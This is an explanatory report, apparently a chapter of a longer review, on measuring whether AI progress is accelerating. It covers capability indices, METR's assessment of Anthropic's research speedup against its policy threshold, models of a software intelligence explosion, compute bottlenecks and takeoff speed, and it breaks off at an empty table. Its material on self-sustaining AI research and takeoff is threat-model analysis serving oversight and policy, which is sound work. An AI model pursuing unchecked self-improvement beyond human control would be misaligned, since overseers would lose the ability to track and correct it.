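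A single test rarely stays useful for more than a few years, because models go from failing almost every question to answering almost all of them. A capability index covers a longer period by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its indices with item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for an index of mathematical ability:

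probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model one unit more able has a 73% chance, and a model two units more able has an 88% chance. Epoch estimates the values that best fit all the recorded answers. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

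The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which can include models the company has not released.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task and assumes that tasks which take them longer are harder. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. For example, a model that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours.

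Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no single one covers the range from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to current models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the suite had 170 tasks, of which 66 took people no more than 30 seconds and only seven were AI research tasks of eight hours or more. Most of the rest came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

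METR has since added longer tasks, but the suite still has too few hard ones. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of improvement, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR (2026) found that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a model's time horizon is specific to one kind of work.

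### Testing for a change of slope

The simplest test for acceleration divides the data at some date, fits a straight line to the models' scores on each side, and compares the two slopes. If the later line rises 20 points a year and the earlier one 10, the ratio is 2. But two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, even if nothing has changed. A better test is whether the two-line fit predicts later scores more accurately than a single line does.

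In April 2026, Epoch ran this test with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, curves that accelerated predicted best. The most accurate curve used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

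Epoch AI had earlier estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* finds a larger change using METR's revised data. Before 2024, the time horizon grew roughly threefold each year, and since then it has grown tenfold each year. At the newer rate, it would double about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate.

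The fourth measure in Epoch's test, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

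The acceleration in AI progress in 2024 probably had little to do with AI doing research. It coincided with a new way of training models and with developers letting them compute for longer before answering. Faster improvement is therefore weak evidence that AI is automating research, unless other evidence rules out such causes.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much one model can affect the result. The trend line for the company's earlier leading models rose 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Anthropic calculated that the trend had become 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep, depending on the date at which it divided the data.

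A rough calculation explains the spread. If the trend sped up *T* years before Mythos Preview, its slope had to rise by 5.8/*T* points a year to reach the new score, so a later start implies a larger rise.

| Assumed start of the faster trend | New slope (points per year) | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months before | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 months before | 48.4 | 3.6 |

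The score is the same in every row, but a late starting date attributes the whole jump to a few weeks. Only further models can show whether the jump was the start of a trend. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, could not settle this because it was weaker than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier. It scored one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought the most plausible were that the score was an outlier or that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which is consistent with a larger model.

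### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, Anthropic had enough newer models for a better test, some of them unreleased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of acceleration at an AI company. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

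METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

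The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside the company could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could still have argued that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the trend had not changed.

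Other choices of method affect the estimate more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the error within one method. When METR included every developer's models, the ratio was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

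METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although other causes had probably been important in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In informal polls, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought.

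The assessment covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. METR thinks it could have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or if the AECI gives too much weight to checkable work. It could have underestimated the acceleration if automation sped up progress again in the most recent months or if the AECI missed gains in practical usefulness. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

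Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than it would like. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had checked that person's work.

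### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of progress at least twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, so an estimate close to two was bound to cause disagreement. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

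METR checked the confidential figures and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

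Ajeya Cotra compared the November assessment, which covered the following months, with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. She now works at METR but did not present this as the organisation's position. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied to METR's findings in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of the findings but thought it hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and promised an analysis of Anthropic's position under the policy within weeks.

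Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts. The day before the announcement, the company had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement concerned where research is heading, not that single model.

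METR's central figures alone would not quite have settled the matter in Cotra's favour. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the rate by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. With the same 80% share, AI would have doubled the rate only if total progress were 2.67 times as fast as before, which is within the range METR considered possible.

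The result also depends on what would have happened without AI. Anthropic believed that the 2025 speedup had other causes but that AI was a key reason the faster pace continued. If progress would otherwise have fallen back to its old rate, then AI doubled the rate of progress. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that progress would have slowed without AI, and nobody observed such a slowdown.

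A company that announces the threshold based on a forecast has more time to prepare. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and in early November it added that this had happened before. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark trend. According to Zinner, the prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

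### Whether "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Another objection to estimates from a capability index is that index points have no natural unit. The step from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of improvement as the step from 150 to 160. The two steps are equal on the index only because of the formula that relates ability to test scores, and a different formula could fit the same scores while stretching the top of the scale.

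For example, suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year for 18 months and then by 28 points a year for 12 months. Their rate of improvement has doubled. If each point were worth 1% more than the point below it, the average rate would have risen by a factor of 2.6. If each were worth 1% less, it would have risen by a factor of 1.6. The models rank in the same order on all three scales.

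Time horizons are measured in familiar units, but whether they show acceleration still depends on how progress is counted. If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it grows by one hour in the first half-year and by two in the next. Progress is therefore accelerating if counted in hours but steady if counted in doublings. Evaluators normally count doublings, so they find acceleration only when the doubling time gets shorter. This is a convention, but a sensible one, because an extra hour is a much larger improvement for a model that can manage only one hour than for a model that can manage forty.

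Anthropic's definition counts progress in years, which avoids the problem when comparing companies that made the same gains, but not when measuring progress at the frontier. If one company took two years to get from one level to another and a competitor took one, the competitor was twice as fast on any scale. But when a company reaches a new level, estimating how long its latest gains would have taken at the old rate requires extending the old trend beyond the data. That estimate depends on the scale, because a trend that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

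The objection does not apply to a sudden break in the trend. Smoothly stretching a scale changes the slopes just before and just after a given moment by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But evaluators have too few models to measure a slope over a few weeks, so they have to compare longer periods. METR's comparison covers two and a half years, during which the meaning of a point could easily change. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that its rate doubled.

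Measuring progress in effective computing power would help, because a given factor of improvement means the same at any level of ability. A factor of 81, for example, means that the old methods would have needed 81 times as much computing to produce an equally good model. Estimating this factor requires training models with both old and new methods, which outsiders can seldom afford at the frontier. Another option is to count results that people value for their own sake, such as the software flaws a model finds or the mathematics problems it solves.

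### Discoveries outside AI companies

In August 2026, METR collected public records of discoveries to see whether AI had raised the total rate of discovery, including discoveries people made without AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* treats January 2026 as a possible breakpoint and finds the clearest change in reports of security flaws. The table compares four sources, including cURL (a program for transferring data) and OpenSSL (an encryption library).

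| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

At Microsoft, almost none of the increase in reported flaws is credited to AI. People may be using AI without reporting it, or looking harder because they fear that attackers have it. The extra flaws may also matter less on average. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so this gap could still close.

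In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but not every paper contains a discovery. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance, though most are so short that years pass without a solution. From 2019 to 2025, just under two problems a year were solved from Ben Green's list of 100. By August 2026, people and AI systems had settled two more and half of another. METR considers such lists weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems seem to have become more frequent, but METR could not build a reliable record of earlier solutions for comparison.

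METR examined seven long-running records of optimisation, the work of making a known procedure faster or better, and found no dramatic acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. AI has contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun and to a similar contest for image recognition, but neither record shows a clear break from its earlier trend. METR found this puzzling, because optimisation has a clear measure of success and researchers have reported that AI can improve on existing results cheaply.

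This exception matters because much AI research is also optimisation. METR suggests several reasons for the difference between fields, including how much people spend on AI in each and how well the work suits current models. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. If secrecy is the main reason, flat public records are consistent with a doubling inside Anthropic, but if the work is hard to speed up, those records are a reason to doubt that AI caused most of that doubling.

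### What attribution to AI would require

To attribute an acceleration to AI, an evaluator has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Even if growth in training compute is ruled out, the acceleration could have come from more researchers, better data or a new training method like the one behind the acceleration of 2024. AI may also have helped produce the better data or the new method. The evaluator would therefore have to trace individual improvements and judge whether people would have found each one without AI, and how much later.

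Estimates of research uplift make METR's figure of 80% plausible, but most of the evidence on uplift comes from people judging their own productivity. Under Redwood Research's assumptions about computing power, multiplying overall progress by 1.67 requires AI research to go twice as fast, which takes an uplift of about 3.5. That is close to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and above Kwa's estimate of 2.5. The twelvefold uplift that staff reported in October would have made overall progress about three times as fast.

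Comparing teams within a company would provide more direct evidence. If AI caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up most in the areas where researchers relied on it most. However, teams adopt AI soonest where it works best, and these may be areas where progress was already getting easier. Randomly choosing which teams use AI would solve this problem, but few companies would make some of their researchers work without it for months. A less disruptive experiment would give every team AI and randomly choose which teams get the newest model and which use the one from six months earlier. This would measure only how much the latest improvement contributes, but the company could repeat the experiment with each new model.

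## When faster AI research sustains itself

Anthropic chose a factor of two for its threshold and OpenAI a factor of five, but nothing about AI research changes at exactly either speed. A less arbitrary threshold would be the point at which each round of AI progress speeds up research enough for the next round to come sooner. Below that point, progress would slow down unless companies kept adding chips and human researchers. Above it, progress would keep accelerating even if they stopped. Economists who model this self-sustaining acceleration call it a software intelligence explosion.

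### The return to software research

Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find, can also describe research on AI software. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per chip. If AI does all the research and a company has a fixed number of chips, *C*, its research workforce is C × A. Replacing human researchers with this workforce, as Ord does, gives:

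growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ / A^β = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software supplies more AI researchers, but each improvement also uses up ideas, so the next one takes more work. The growth rate rises over time if λ/β, the return to software research, is greater than 1. If λ is 1, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

With a return of 1.3, doubling total research makes software about 2.5 times as efficient, so the same chips supply 2.5 times as much labour, which is more than enough to double total research again in the same time. With a return of 0.7, the chips supply only 1.6 times as much labour, and the next doubling takes longer. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

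| Return | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months | 14 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 64 times |
| 1.3 | 3.2 months | 1.4 months | more than 12,000 times |

At a return of 1.3, each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. But a return only slightly above 1 would make little difference at first. At 1.05, software would be 95 times as efficient after three years, compared with 64 times at exactly 1.

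### Estimates from past software research

The return is the same ratio that Trammell and Korinek put at about 5 for computer chips and 1/3 for the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* studies it for software, the closest available proxy for AI research. If progress has been steady for some years, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a simple estimate of the return.

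According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the return between 1 and 4 in a 2025 report for Forethought. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares this range with estimates by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
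|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and the evidence for returns above 1 is only suggestive. One difficulty is that AI companies were buying far more chips while they hired more researchers. If the extra chips produced some of the gains, dividing those gains by growth in staff alone overstates the return.

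Eth and Davidson's condition also assumes that AI already does all the research, so it doesn't cover the period when people still do part of it.

### Capability and efficiency

In the simple equation, quantity can always make up for quality, so enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks instead. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on that share per unit of computing power.

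If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Even unlimited AI labour could not speed up research by more than this factor:

maximum speedup = 1 / (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, σ is zero and the maximum falls to 2 times and 10 times, respectively.

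If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Its workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

- Efficiency: λ × η > β
- Capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Each 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Nobody can measure η or μ directly, because technology has no natural unit. But if progress has been steady, the conditions become ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate:

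efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort > 1

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort) > 1

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale) and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.86). The efficiency return is therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

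To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure is shaky because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30% and the capability return to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

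Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published studies and much of the data predates today's AI research. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the draws.

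Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Tadepalli's estimate is a weighted average of four studies. On their own, three of them would put the efficiency return between 1.07 and 1.36, but the fourth would put it at only 0.10:

| What the study measured | Growth in efficiency per year (log scale) | Efficiency return |
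|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run AI at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The cost of running AI researchers is what matters in Tadepalli's model, so the first row is the most relevant and gets half the weight. But its estimate comes from a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold growth a year.

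### Whether experiments need more chips

Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips might be unable to test what they come up with. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

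Under the square-root rule, this objection raises the return needed for self-sustaining progress to above 2, because better software speeds up research only half as strongly when the number of experiments is fixed. None of the central estimates is that high.

However, better software can also reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. If an experiment that used to need 1,000 chips now needs 500, the company can run twice as many, and the threshold falls back to 1. This works only if smaller experiments still show what will work in the largest models. If every useful test has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of tests the company can run.

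In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by using data from AI companies to estimate how far they shift from researchers to computing power when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries. Counting all research computing, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips. Counting experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which seems right, since the answer depends on which experiments matter.

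Research on the sources of past progress gives the objection some support. Hans Gundlach and colleagues identified the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of about 2,700, while changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. Efficiency gains might therefore mostly stop if companies stopped buying chips. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With fixed hardware, they might have found different methods.

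A company could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### The strength of the loop today

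Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself at present, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software efficiency

Progress sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of AI capability to software efficiency, and the effect of capability on research productivity. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is estimated at 6.5, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. Each additional point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 / 6.5)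 for progress to sustain itself.

The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Even if AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has risen by only 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If researchers are instead 1.55 times as productive, as Redwood Research guesses, the loop strength would be about 0.18.

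But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October 2026. If that figure and the earlier fourfold one were both accurate, the loop would have passed the threshold provided the newer model scored at most about seven points higher. Those polls are weak evidence, but the calculation shows that the answer could change quickly.

Loop strength has an advantage over other measures of acceleration because it doesn't depend on the units of the capability index. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points between any two models, each point would raise research effort half as much, but each efficiency gain would add twice as many points, leaving loop strength unchanged.

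The middle quantity, the response of research effort to capability, can also be estimated from a company's spending. If the company divides its research budget efficiently, this response equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers multiplied by the value of one ECI point in extra AI labour. Estimates of that value from older data range from 15% to 30%. At 30%, the loop would sustain itself once running AI researchers took up about half of research spending, but at 15%, even the whole budget would not be enough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company publishes the share of its total research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

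In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the effect of better models on the pace of software research as the most uncertain link and says it cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. METR also explains that the paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full automation. Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" for AI that can build its own successor, and says that AI has not reached that point. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if returns were below 1. Progress could also begin to sustain itself while people still did some of the work.

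An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI can improve only a component that uses half of the computing power for training, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some components have a natural limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Finally, the loop might speed up only work that a computer can check. AI could then get rapidly better at improving its own software without getting better at the same pace in most other jobs.

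### How fast the cycle can turn

Ord argues that feedback comes in cycles, in which a company trains a model, uses it for research, and builds the results into its successor. Efficiency therefore would not become infinite on a particular date, even with returns well above 1. The formula implies that it would because it assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next.

If every cycle takes six months, only six fit into three years. Efficiency might rise tenfold in the first cycle, a hundredfold in the second and a thousandfold in the third, but it would still be finite after any number of cycles. Growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a vertical asymptote, the date at which a curve goes to infinity.

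To reach an asymptote, the cycle has to shorten quickly enough. If it takes six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many cycles fit into a single year, and efficiency becomes infinite within that year even if each cycle adds the same modest amount. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also approach zero length, but they add up to an infinite time, so they never produce an asymptote.

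Ord thinks some minimum cycle time is very likely, because training and testing a model take time however clever the researchers are. This is a good reason to reject forecasts of infinite growth, but progress could still be very fast. Suppose the return is 1.3, as in the earlier example, but no cycle can take less than a month and each one at most doubles efficiency. Progress would accelerate for the first 12 doublings and then settle at one doubling a month, which is about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects growth of this general kind to level off as it approaches some limit, such as what the hardware can do.

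Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A return above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but the outcome depends on returns at levels of AI that nobody has reached. A return of 1.3 could fall below 1 after a few doublings if researchers run out of easy improvements, and a new method could raise a return of 0.8 above 1. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading companies to report their cycle times, which governments could track alongside changes in the return.

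### Using the condition as a threshold

The condition is better justified than a doubling or a fivefold speedup, but estimates of it are still too uncertain to trigger policy. The 95% interval for Tadepalli's efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom of the interval, each doubling of efficiency would take more than twice as long as the one before, and at the top it would take about a third less time. A government would want very different policies in these two cases.

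The return is so uncertain that the outcome of a legal test would depend on who had the burden of proof. If a law required companies to show with 95% confidence that the return was below 1, none could do so today, nor could a regulator show that it was above 1. If the true return is 1.3, researchers would have to reduce the uncertainty to about a third of its present size to show with 95% confidence that the return exceeds 1.

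The same problem affects Tadepalli's proposal that governments could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress. They would need to reduce the efficiency return by about 6% at the central estimate and by 60% at the top of the interval.

Some difficulty would remain even with better data, because the condition assumes fixed hardware and staff, while AI companies keep adding both. A company could test it on a small scale by keeping the chips and staff on one project fixed and checking whether AI's improvements came faster and faster. But a small project might depend less on large experiments than work on the company's best models does.

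A return of 1 is also the wrong threshold for some purposes. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without any further acceleration. A decade of progress would then take a year, and governments would have little time to respond even though the loop never sustained itself.

For now, the condition is more useful for deciding what to measure. A practical trigger could use the share of research spending that goes to running AI, or a sustained shortening of the development cycle. Growth in efficiency is the most valuable figure to collect, and companies are well placed to measure it because they can run their old and new models on the same research tasks and compare how much computing power each needs to do equally good work.

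## Takeoff speed and whether research or the economy accelerates first

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world goes from AI with modest effects to AI with overwhelming effects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts notes that people seldom specify what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world grows. These changes can happen years apart, so a threshold that measures one may not give warning of the other.

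### Three measures of takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

| Doubling time | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name, because doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. That is about six times today's rate and almost within Cotra's range for transformative AI. If the growth rate doubles every year until it reaches 100%, the economy grows by 6%, 12.5%, 25% and 50% in the four preceding years. Output multiplies by 2.2 over those years, so takeoff is slow. If the growth rate triples every year instead, output multiplies by less than 1.6 over the same period, and takeoff is fast.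 The dividing line is a growth rate that rises about 2.2-fold each year. At that pace, the economy would go from 3% growth to doubling annually in about four and a half years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that if a slow and a fast takeoff end on the same date, AI is more powerful at every earlier moment in the slow one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that they need not end on the same date. People who expect a slow takeoff often also expect superintelligence later, which would delay AI's large effects too.

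Tom Davidson's measure avoids output altogether. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and ends when it could do all of them. It requires only that AI be capable enough, whether or not any company has adapted it to the job. Davidson gives the following probabilities, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100:

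| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Takeoff looks slower when Davidson counts only AI research, because the measured period starts earlier. He expects AI to take over research tasks before other tasks, so by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it can already do more than 20% of AI research, and progress is already speeding up.

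A third approach measures takeoff by the progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts how the multiplier would rise. It defines the multiplier for software alone. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without any AI developed after 2024. The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stops growing.

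| Milestone | Median date | Multiplier | Time to next milestone if people worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
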